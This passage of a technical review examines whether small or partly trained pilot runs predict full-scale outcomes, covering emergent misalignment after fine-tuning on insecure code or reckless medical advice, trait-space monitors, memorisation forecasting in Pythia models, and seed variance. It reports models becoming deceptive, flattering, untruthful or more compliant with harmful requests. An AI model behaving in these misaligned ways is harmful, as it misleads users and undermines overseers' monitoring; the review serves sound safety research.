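The small models did give some warning that fine-tuning could make answers less truthful. Schreiber and Goldstein also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Training on insecure code made answers significantly less truthful in 13 runs, four of them on models below 30 billion parameters. A pilot's value therefore depends on which behaviour the developer measures, even when the model and training data are the same.

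The seed greatly affected how soon fine-tuning made the model less truthful. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the last checkpoint without a significant loss of truthfulness was step 20 with one seed and step 3 with the other. At step 3, the model trained with the second seed had learned only 5.9% of the coding task.

### The same models trained on medical advice

Schreiber and Goldstein then replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice. This time, all 12 models became significantly misaligned on the sentence-completion test, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct and both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation between size and the gap rose to 0.90.

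With medical data, the last clean checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4 in 11 models, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no clean checkpoint, so an 8-step pilot would have revealed misalignment in every model. Researchers could also have predicted from a pilot on a small model that the large one would be affected, but they would probably have underestimated how badly.

Some of this early misalignment may not be emergent in the strict sense. The test includes sentences about human safety and welfare, and training on reckless medical advice teaches a model to disregard both. Untruthfulness is further from the training task and was less predictable. It appeared in 7 of the 12 models by the end of training. An 8-step pilot would have detected it in three of these, while the other four still had clean checkpoints at step 20 or later.

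### Misalignment in much smaller models

Other teams had already found emergent misalignment in models with far fewer than 200 billion parameters. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues created datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports, and reported the effect in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. A "model organism" is a model deliberately given a flaw to make that flaw easier to study.

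Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on these datasets in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*. On 168 questions outside the training topics, between 27% and 35% of its answers were misaligned but coherent. A developer running a 3-billion-parameter pilot on this kind of data would easily have seen the effect.

Different training schedules may explain part of the contrast with Schreiber and Goldstein's small models. Haseeb and Tahir's runs used batches of 16 and lasted 337 to 397 updates. Schreiber and Goldstein trained on a similar number of examples but updated the weights only about 40 times, so the same number of steps can be a very different share of each run.

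Studies also disagree about whether larger models are more susceptible. Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein report that the larger ones were less misaligned. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.63 but was not significant (p = 0.07), so the trend could easily be noise. The study's statistical power was 49%, which means it had only about an even chance of detecting a real correlation.

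Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship in eight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each model on 13 datasets and measured changes in eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For a behaviour that occurs at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, their score is

$$\Delta_b=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

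so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. On average, Gemma-3-4B scored 0.217 and Gemma-3-12B 0.220, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.236 and Qwen3-32B 0.197. The smaller model of each pair would have been a good guide to the larger one's average. It would have been less reliable for individual behaviours. Gemma-3-4B hardly became more flattering (0.005), but Gemma-3-12B did (0.116).

Scores varied more between model families than between these sizes. Ministral-3-14B had the highest score, 0.565, but it also lost general ability, which may explain part of the increase. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.001. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its architecture limited the training, because LoRA could modify attention in just 16 of its 64 layers. They trained each combination of model and data with only one seed.

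Size also mattered when Qwen3 models were trained repeatedly on their own outputs. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that compliance with harmful requests increased more in larger models, across sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. At 0.6 billion, compliance fell, partly because that model complied so often to begin with, so a pilot at that size would have predicted the wrong direction of change for larger models.

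### How the data could explain the disagreement

The medical experiment is the strongest evidence that the data affect how large a model must be to show misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein changed the data but kept the same models and test, misalignment appeared in all the models instead of mainly the largest. Insecure code is also a weak cause of misalignment in other studies. After training on insecure code, Domingues and colleagues found an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues made popular, although the models became more discriminatory on a larger test.

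Format seems to be one reason. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of training examples but kept their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code and insecure code into advice about programming. The code versions produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions. The usual test questions ask for advice or opinions, so a model trained on bad advice doesn't have to generalise as far to answer them badly.

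Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They varied the topic of the training data (medicine, finance or sport) separately from the task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread easily to new topics but less easily to new tasks. Completing code is a very different task from answering a personal question, which may be why training on code needs a larger model or more training to have the same effect.

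The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how misalignment is defined. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. By this standard, fine-tuning on incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, but fine-tuning on answers written in the voice of an "evil" character produced much more. Some of the small models that look misaligned in other studies may only be giving bad advice.

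Differences in data and definitions can therefore explain why small models are affected in some studies but not others, but not why Dickson's trend ran in the opposite direction. The reversal may be due to chance, or there may be no consistent trend below about 70 billion parameters, as the results of Domingues and colleagues suggest.

The data may also determine whether misalignment appears late in training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) mostly trained 32-billion-parameter models and generally saw misalignment increase as the training loss fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried on risky financial advice gave a substantially better-aligned model at the same or lower loss. A pilot trained on that kind of data would probably be somewhat misaligned by the time it had learned much of the task.

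Before any fine-tuning, a developer can use the training data to forecast which prompts a model will answer harmfully if it becomes misaligned, but not whether it will become misaligned. Li and colleagues recorded the original model's activations on the training prompts and on each test prompt, in six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The closer a test prompt was to the average training prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer.

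### Signals inside the model

If misalignment appears late in a run, a pilot could still predict it from an earlier internal change. Turner and colleagues reported a possible signal of this kind after training with the smallest possible LoRA, in which each added matrix is the product of two vectors. The direction of training changed abruptly around the time the model became misaligned.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same transition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. If $v_t$ is one of the LoRA vectors at step $t$, the measure is

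$$c_t=\cos\big(v_{t-5}-v_t,\;v_{t+5}-v_t\big).$$

When the vector moves in a straight line, the points before and after step $t$ lie in opposite directions from $v_t$, so $c_t$ is −1. If the vector turns back on itself, $c_t$ is +1. Rao and colleagues trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They saw a spike near step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't match the rise in misalignment, and no such spike appeared when they misaligned the model again. However, they seem to compare the spike from the smallest LoRA with the behaviour of a model trained with a larger one, so their result doesn't cleanly refute a link between the spike and misalignment.

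Even a reliable turn in these vectors would reveal little about the mechanism, because it shows how the weights move rather than what they compute. Fierro and Roger's signal, which measures whether the weight changes point in the same direction as a known "misalignment" direction, has the same limitation. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, this signal can detect misalignment during training without testing behaviour, but the evidence covers only 7-billion-parameter models. If a pilot stops before misalignment begins, a signal that detects it only as it happens would not be enough.

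Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested directly whether an internal signal comes first. They worked with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each trait, they found a direction in the original model's activations by comparing prompts that encouraged the trait with prompts that discouraged it. If $\bar h_k$ is the model's average activation on neutral questions at checkpoint $k$, and $d_j$ the direction for trait $j$, the movement along that trait is

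$$\Delta s_j^{(k)}=(\bar h_k-\bar h_0)\cdot d_j.$$

They trained a predictor to estimate the current misalignment rate from these seven numbers, then applied it to datasets it had not seen. It missed only 4 of 217 checkpoints at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned. But it rarely gave advance warning. In 24 runs that became misaligned, it flagged the misalignment before it appeared in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in 4. The team saved checkpoints every 10 steps, so they could have missed warnings that came only a few steps early.

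Nghiem and colleagues could run a real forecasting test on the same data by predicting the final misalignment rate from the activations at step 10 or 20. They would need to measure more than how far the activations have moved, because two Llama-3.1-8B runs moved almost equally far along the main direction of change but ended with very different rates. The run trained on insecure code gave 4.0% misaligned answers, and the run trained on subtle misinformation gave 29.2%.

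The monitor also transferred unevenly to larger models. Without recalibration, the version that worked best on the smaller models missed every misaligned checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. After recalibration, it missed 16.4%. The original monitor transferred well to Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, so size can't be the only cause of the failure.

Arnold and Lörch's study of behavioural phases is relevant to timing, though it doesn't concern internal signals. As Schreiber and Goldstein summarise it, changes in style and persona peak first, and alignment deteriorates last. Alignment also accounts for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour. A pilot could therefore show a large change in how the model writes without showing whether misalignment will follow.

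Of the studies discussed here, Haseeb and Tahir's comes closest to identifying a circuit. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a misaligned model into the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and measured how far the activations moved towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Of the 368 candidate heads, three ranked in the top five for all three datasets. They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads in each misaligned model with the original model's outputs.

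| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sport | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

This is causal evidence that the heads contribute to misalignment, although the test used only nine questions. A pilot on one kind of bad advice might therefore identify some of the heads that matter for another kind. But Haseeb and Tahir examined only finished models of one size, so their results don't show when the heads become important or whether a larger model has similar ones.

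A pilot run that fine-tunes on bad advice may also be a poor guide to how insecure code causes misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Li and colleagues found that the direction associated with misalignment after training on insecure code was almost unrelated to the one after training on bad medical advice. Removing the medical-advice direction from the medical model reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%.

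The internal features involved in misalignment may also change during a longer run. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that constrains selected internal features during fine-tuning to prevent misalignment. It worked for one epoch, but the misalignment returned with further training, even with the constraints still in place. It may have come to rely on other features, or the constraints may have become too weak to control the selected ones. In either case, a one-epoch pilot would have wrongly suggested that controlling those features was enough.

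## Memorised text: small models against partly trained large ones

A developer with only enough compute for part of a full run can either train a smaller model to the end or train the large model for part of its schedule. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) compared what each option could predict with a given amount of compute. They studied pretraining and forecast which passages of its training text a model would repeat word for word, which is a behaviour rather than a circuit.

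They had in mind an engineer who has a small set of texts, such as personal details, that a large model should not memorise, and who wants to know before paying for the whole run whether the model will memorise them.

### Scoring forecasts of individual strings

To test for memorisation, Biderman and colleagues gave a model 32 tokens from its training data and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. If $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the true continuation and $x_i$ the model's token, the memorisation score is

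$$M=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\mathbf 1[x_i=y_i],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. A string counts as memorised only if $M=1$. They used the Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which all read their training text in the same order. The forecast was simply that the finished 12B model would memorise the strings the pilot had memorised.

Accuracy is a poor score for this forecast. Pythia-12B memorised only 1.62% of strings, so someone who predicted that it would memorise nothing would be right 98.4% of the time. A forecast from the 70M model would be right 98.7% of the time, even though it misses four out of five memorised strings. The study therefore reports two other scores:

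$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{strings memorised by both}}{\text{strings memorised by the pilot}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{strings memorised by both}}{\text{strings memorised by the full model}}.$$

Recall matters more than precision to the engineer, because a miss means paying for a large model that can leak private text, while a false alarm means abandoning a cheap pilot that was harmless.

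### The two pilots at equal cost

Biderman and colleagues estimate the computation for a training run as

$$C = 6\times\text{parameters}\times\text{tokens}.$$

Training a smaller model on all the data therefore takes a fraction of the full run's compute equal to its parameter count divided by the 12B model's. For a partly trained 12B model, the fraction is the share of the full schedule's 146 million sequences that it has been trained on. The table lists both kinds of pilot in order of compute.

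| Pilot | Share of full cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, full schedule | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| 160M, full schedule | 1.3% | 94.8% | 28.9% |
| 410M, full schedule | 3.4% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.0B, full schedule | 8% | 93.1% | 51.2% |
| 1.4B, full schedule | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 12B, 23 million sequences | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 2.8B, full schedule | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| 12B, 44 million sequences | 30% | 91.5% | 57.5% |
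| 12B, 65 million sequences | 45% | 91.3% | 64.1% |
| 6.9B, full schedule | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B, 85 million sequences | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12B, 105 million sequences | 72% | 91.6% | 80.9% |
| 12B, 126 million sequences | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

Suppose the engineer has 58% of the full run's compute, or about $1.25\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. This is enough to train the 6.9B model on its whole schedule of about 300 billion tokens, or the 12B model on about 175 billion. Of every 1,000 strings that the finished 12B model memorises, the smaller model would identify 795 and the partly trained one 711. The smaller model would also raise more false alarms, about 104 compared with 69. Since misses are the more serious error, the smaller model is the better pilot. On a second set of Pythia models, trained on text with duplicates removed, the smaller model's recall was again higher,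 at 80.7% compared with 72.4%.

The small models also do well at lower compute budgets. The 1.0B model had slightly higher recall than the earliest 12B checkpoint with about half the compute, and the 2.8B model slightly beat a 12B checkpoint that used nearly twice as much.

None of the low-compute pilots is good enough for the engineer's purpose, however. If a pilot has memorised a string, the full model very probably will too, but a pilot's failure to memorise it is only weak evidence that the full model won't. The 12B model has a 1.62% chance of memorising a randomly chosen string. If the 70M model has not memorised the string, the chance is still 1.3%. If the 6.9B model has not memorised it, the chance falls to about 0.3%, but training that model takes more than half the compute of the full run. Biderman and colleagues conclude that much smaller models don't work for this task and that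 partial checkpoints are similarly ineffective once compute is taken into account.

Because of an error in the analysis code, an earlier draft reported recall above 90% for every 12B checkpoint and recommended these checkpoints over smaller models. The corrected version withdrew this conclusion.

The best choice also depends on the compute available. Below about 1% of the full run's compute, a larger model stopped early predicted better than a smaller one trained for longer. Between about 1% and 10%, model size made no difference for the same compute, and above that the smallest model did best. For budgets above 1%, Biderman and colleagues recommend the smallest model that can use the whole budget without training on more tokens than the full run. At 10%, that would be a 1.2B model trained on all the data.

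### Where the sensitive text goes

A partly trained model can't have memorised text it hasn't yet been trained on, so Biderman and colleagues compared checkpoints on the first 23 million sequences, which all of them had been trained on. They also advise engineers to put the sensitive text near the start of the pilot's data, on the assumption that a string's position doesn't affect whether the model memorises it.

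Later work contradicts that assumption. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, measured how much training on a group of sequences improves a model's predictions of those same sequences. If $\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log-probability that checkpoint $c$ assigns to the sequences seen at step $g$, and $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ the average for text the model never trains on, their estimate is

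$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big[\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big]-\big[\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

Subtracting the second bracket removes the model's general improvement. If the log-probability of the trained sequences rises by 30 and that of unseen text rises by 25, training on those particular sequences accounts for the remaining 5.

At the end of one pass through the data, the Pythia models retained the most recent sequences best and had lost many earlier ones. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, found the same bias towards recent text in another model, Amber. A pilot could therefore understate the risk if the sensitive text comes first in the pilot but last in the full run. Training a small model to the end allows the text to be placed at the same point in the schedule as in the full run, which isn't possible with a model stopped early.

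Both kinds of pilot also memorise less than the full-scale model. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), researchers inserted new sequences into the training data of 160M and 2.8B Pythia models, starting from checkpoints at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps. Later checkpoints memorised more, and the 2.8B model memorised more after 20 exposures than the 160M model did after 40. A forecast that flags only the strings a pilot has memorised is therefore likely to miss many of the strings the full-scale model memorises.

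### Forecasts that don't wait for memorisation

In *Position*, a June 2026 paper calling for more research on how training produces behaviour, Biderman, Khan and colleagues still list the prediction of individual memorised strings as an open problem. They describe the 2023 method as insufficient, but elsewhere in the paper they repeat the withdrawn claim that checkpoints are better predictors than smaller models.

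More recent methods look for signs that a model is going to memorise something. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, took 128 strings for each Pythia model, half of which the finished model had memorised. At each checkpoint they recorded how well the model predicted a string and how training was affecting it. One measurement was whether updates from the rest of the data pushed the weights towards or away from predicting that string. They then fitted a linear classifier to these measurements.

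For Pythia-1B, the classifier correctly classified 90.6% of held-out strings at step 10,000, 7% of the way through training, and 96.1% by step 40,000. Using only the quality of the model's predictions gave 84.4% accuracy at step 10,000. The extra measurements helped more in the 6.9B model, where they raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%.

These figures would look different on ordinary training data, where memorised strings are rare. If 1.62% of strings were memorised, and the classifier caught 90.6% of them and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the others, only about 14% of its warnings would be correct. An engineer checking a short list of sensitive texts might accept that. A bigger problem is that Eichin and colleagues fitted the classifier using the finished model's results, which a developer wouldn't have. A fair test would fit it on one model and apply it to another.

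They also found a limit on how accurate any such forecast can be. When they repeated the memorisation test on strings that the 2023 study had labelled as memorised, 10–20% failed. They suspect the cause is small numerical differences between computer systems, since one changed token is enough to break a 32-token match.

In one experiment that does concern components, they ranked Pythia-1B's individual weights by how much each had contributed to memorising the sampled strings, then set the top-ranked ones to zero. Using a ranking available by step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, they removed nearly all the memorisation by zeroing a very small share of the weights. With rankings from later in training, they had to zero only a tenth as many. The early ranking therefore identified weights that mattered, but probably also included many that did not need to be zeroed.

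In *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024) tried a similar forecast during fine-tuning. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA to answer multiple-choice questions and paused training when the median loss had fallen by 95%, which happened 20% to 40% of the way through the single epoch. By then the models had learned the easy examples but had not memorised the hard ones. The method flags an example if the correct answer is hard to predict from the model's internal representation of the question, because the model will probably have to memorise that answer.

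A model that gives a multiple-choice answer has no long passage to repeat, so Dentan and colleagues used a different definition of memorisation. An example counted as memorised if, according to a statistical test on the finished model, it was at least 55 times more likely to have been in the training data than not. On average, the forecast caught 65.8% of these examples and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the rest. That is a success for a short fine-tuning pilot, although it missed a third of the memorised examples. An adaptation of the 2023 method raised few false alarms but missed too many memorised examples.

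### Totals and individual items

The number of strings a model will memorise is much easier to forecast than which ones. The precision and recall figures for the small Pythia models can be used to show this, because

$$\frac{\text{number memorised by the pilot}}{\text{number memorised by the full model}}=\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}.$$

By this formula, the 410M model memorised 43% as many strings as the 12B model, and the 1.4B model 60% as many. If the number rises linearly with the logarithm of model size, extrapolating from these two points gives 90% of the 12B model's total. A power law gives 108%. The two pilots together use 15% of the full run's compute and predict the total to within about 10%, but the larger one identifies only 55% of the strings that the 12B model memorised.

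Other studies also find that total memorisation follows regular patterns. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested 20 models and found that the memorisation rate rises steadily with model size within each of six families. The rate differed up to a hundredfold between families, so the pilot has to come from the same family as the full model. Lesci and colleagues found that the 410M model's pattern of memorisation during training predicted the 12B model's well, but they measured averages over groups of sequences and could not tell which individual sequences a model would memorise.

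Totals are easier to forecast than individual strings, partly because individual errors cancel. If a million strings each independently have an even chance of being memorised, the total will nearly always be within about 1,000 of 500,000, but a forecast for any one string will have only an even chance of being right.

The size of a circuit is a total of this kind, and its membership is a list. Circuit size tends to grow with model size in the Pythia family, so a developer might extrapolate it from several small models without knowing which heads the large model will use. Suppose each of 100 heads has an even chance of entering the circuit. Two runs would typically include 45 to 55 heads each but share only about 25. The total is less predictable for 100 heads than for a million strings, and heads that compensate for one another wouldn't be independent, as this example assumes. Still, a forecast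 of circuit size could be correct with an overlap of only about 50%, and the developer wouldn't learn from it which weights to train.

At equal cost, a small model is a better guide to memorised text than a short pilot of the large model, but this advantage may not extend to forecasting which attention heads belong to a circuit. An engineer can look up the same string in a 1B and a 12B model but can't match attention heads across sizes in this way, so only the short pilot can forecast individual heads.

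## Runs that differ only in their random seed

A pilot and the full run have different random seeds, so their outcomes can differ even if the model, data and schedule are the same. The agreement between two full runs with different seeds therefore limits how well a single pilot can predict the full run's outcome.

Suppose a share $p$ of full runs ends in replacement and the rest in reuse. The best imaginable pilot would be another complete full run with a new seed. The two runs match if both end in replacement or both end in reuse, which has probability

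$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

At $p=0.8$ this is $0.64+0.04=0.68$. Always predicting replacement would be right 80% of the time, so a developer who already knew $p$ would do better to ignore the pilot. The pilot is mainly useful for estimating $p$.

The formula treats the two runs as independent. A short pilot with the same seed, data order and learning-rate schedule as the full run is the first part of that run, so the two aren't independent. The pilot can contain information about how the run will end, as the early weights did in Truong's grokking experiments. The limit applies to small-model pilots and to any pilot with a new seed.

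### Fifty pretraining runs

The largest public set of repeated runs comes from pretraining. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds per size. The original models bring the total to ten runs per size. The seed changed both the starting weights and which examples were in each batch. The team measured behaviour and internal representations but did not look for circuits.

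Final test scores were similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both were 410-million-parameter models, and they were the only runs with spikes in their training loss. They are probably the two disturbed runs in which Yao and colleagues saw the leading agreement head change.

Forty pilot runs across the four smaller sizes would not have revealed this problem. But that doesn't prove that larger models are less stable. If such failures were equally likely at every size, two of them would still fall in the same group of ten runs 18% of the time.

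Individual answers varied much more between runs than the scores did. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for identical answers, and found that it settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, two runs would then choose the same option about 62% of the time. As with memorised strings, the total was much easier to forecast than the individual items.

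They also looked in the weights for early signs of instability. A statistical model sorted the checkpoints into five states according to properties such as the size and variance of the weights. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one state too early and never made the normal transition to the next. This deviation appeared long before their test scores fell.

The number of checkpoints a 410-million-parameter run spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final scores. This is limited evidence, because with four free counts fitted to only ten runs, unrelated random numbers would account for 44% on average. Most of the variation also came from the two outliers. The team needed at least the first 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps for a reliable prediction, so a pilot would save only 16% of the training.

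### How many attention heads carry the answer

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared mechanisms directly. It studied IOI, the task with Mary and John, in GPT-2 Small and in five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their seeds. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate.

The test uses pairs of sentences that repeat different names and so have different correct answers. The researchers run the model on one sentence, but replace the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs from the other sentence. The intervention succeeds if the model switches to the other sentence's answer. For each model, they take the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and test all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of sentences.

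The table shows the success rate of the best set of each size, and the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time. "8.4" means head 4 in layer 8, counting from zero.

| Model | Best single head | Best two | Best three | Smallest set above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 8.0, 10.7 |
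| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 8.7, 9.0 |

GPT-2 Small needs three heads, and each of the other five models needs two. OpenAI trained GPT-2 Small on different data with a different recipe, so this isn't purely a seed difference. The three heads are S-inhibition heads from the original IOI study, so the test identifies the heads for that step, not the whole 26-head circuit.

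With a 95% threshold, three of the five seed models still need two heads, but seeds 49 and 343 need three. The count makes a gradual difference look like a jump, since the best pairs range only from 90.5% to 97.5%. In one of the five models, the count at this threshold also went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed. So two checkpoints from one run can differ as much by this measure as models from two seeds.

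No two models use the same pair of heads, but this is weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. Swapping two heads within a layer, along with their weights, leaves a network's output unchanged, so head numbers are arbitrary when the starting weights are different. They can be compared across fine-tuning runs that share a pretrained model, because each head keeps its number. Layers are easier to compare across seeds. All five seed models combine a head in layer 8 with one in layer 9 or 10, so a forecast by layer from any of them would have been nearly right for the others.

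He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, ten needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Two networks chosen at random would need the same number with probability

$$\frac{10\times 9+19\times 18}{30\times 29}\approx 0.50,$$

whereas always predicting three would be right 63% of the time. Here too, a second complete run is a worse forecast than the most common outcome.

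One study of three sizes of Qwen2.5 found that recalling a country's capital took three attention heads at 0.5 billion parameters, two at 1.5 billion and three at 3 billion. With only one model of each size, we can't tell whether size caused the one-head difference or whether new seeds would have changed the counts.

### One run per size can look like an effect of scale

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, show how a difference between seeds can be mistaken for an effect of model size. They trained small transformers, with 200 seeds per model size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that generalised well and one that hardly generalised at all.

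As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably see a sudden improvement, at a point that depended partly on the seeds. Size also limited what the models could learn, since those with only one layer never generalised, however wide they were.

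In another experiment, different runs learned different rules for turning statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fit two rules, one based on grammatical structure and one on word order. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, a model scores 100% if it always uses the grammatical rule and 0% if it always uses word order.

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 80 random seeds at each size. Three-layer models scored around 70%, so most followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Two six-layer runs with the same data could therefore learn opposite rules, and a three-layer pilot would not have revealed either outcome. Accuracy on the training questions would not have distinguished the rules, because both give the right answers there.

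The experiment closest to fine-tuning used Qwen2.5 models. The team replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When 10% of the data came from MMLU, the 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it didn't produce valid answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the score for guessing. Runs in the higher-scoring group had therefore often learned little more than the answer format.

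All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or higher on the same mixture. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the larger model trained for five epochs and the smaller one for two. Randomising whole layers also introduces more variation than ordinary fine-tuning does. But the two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the probability of the correct answer instead of scoring answers as right or wrong, so they aren't an artefact of that scoring.

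The two seeds per model in most of the emergent misalignment runs are far too few to reveal clusters like these.

### How much fine-tuning scores vary

In ordinary fine-tuning, the effect of the seed depends heavily on the task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on 13 language tasks with five seeds each. Their formula for spread gives a standard deviation, though they call it a variance.

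| Task | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Same answer from two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 85.1% | 0.2 | 94.8% |
| Word meaning (WiC) | 68.4% | 2.8 | 79.1% |
| Cause and effect (COPA) | 73.2% | 12.8 | 67.6% |
| Textual entailment (RTE) | 69.6% | 18.2 | 71.8% |

The scores on textual entailment vary too much to be small fluctuations around 70%. Three runs at about 85% and two at about 47%, slightly below guessing, would give almost exactly this mean and standard deviation. The model also averaged 84% on another version of the same task, so it is plausible that some runs failed completely and that none scored near the mean.

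Runs with similar scores can give different answers. On the word-meaning task, the standard deviation of the scores was less than 3 points, yet two runs disagreed on about one question in five. Runs tended to agree more when the training set was larger, but the relationship was weak.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that the seed affected one outcome greatly and another not at all. They used LoRA to teach models to reason in Greek, and trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting LoRA matrices and the order of the data. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In the weakest run, 41% of the answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

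The models reasoned in Greek in all three runs, although the original models never did so in 1,000 answers, even when the question was in Greek. One pilot would have been enough to forecast the switch to Greek, but it could have missed the final accuracy by nearly 8 points.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculate how many seeds it takes to detect a difference $\Delta$ between two training methods when scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$. For a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs

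$$n \gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With $\sigma=4.4$ points, this is about 11 runs per method for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2 points. These numbers are rough, because three runs give a very poor estimate of $\sigma$, and the formula assumes a bell-shaped distribution rather than occasional failures.

### Different LoRA weights, similar predictions

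Comparing weights can greatly exaggerate how much two LoRA runs differ. LoRA writes the change to a frozen matrix as $\Delta W=BA$, where $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix and $\eta$ the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent gives $B=-\eta GA^\top$, so

$$\Delta W=-\eta\,G A^\top A.$$

The factor $A^\top A$ restricts the update to $r$ random input directions, where $r$ is the rank of the LoRA matrices. Different seeds give almost entirely different directions. Even if $G$ is the same in both runs, the expected cosine similarity of the updates is about $r/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. At rank 32 with 2,560 inputs, this is about 0.01. The output directions can still be similar because they come from $G$.

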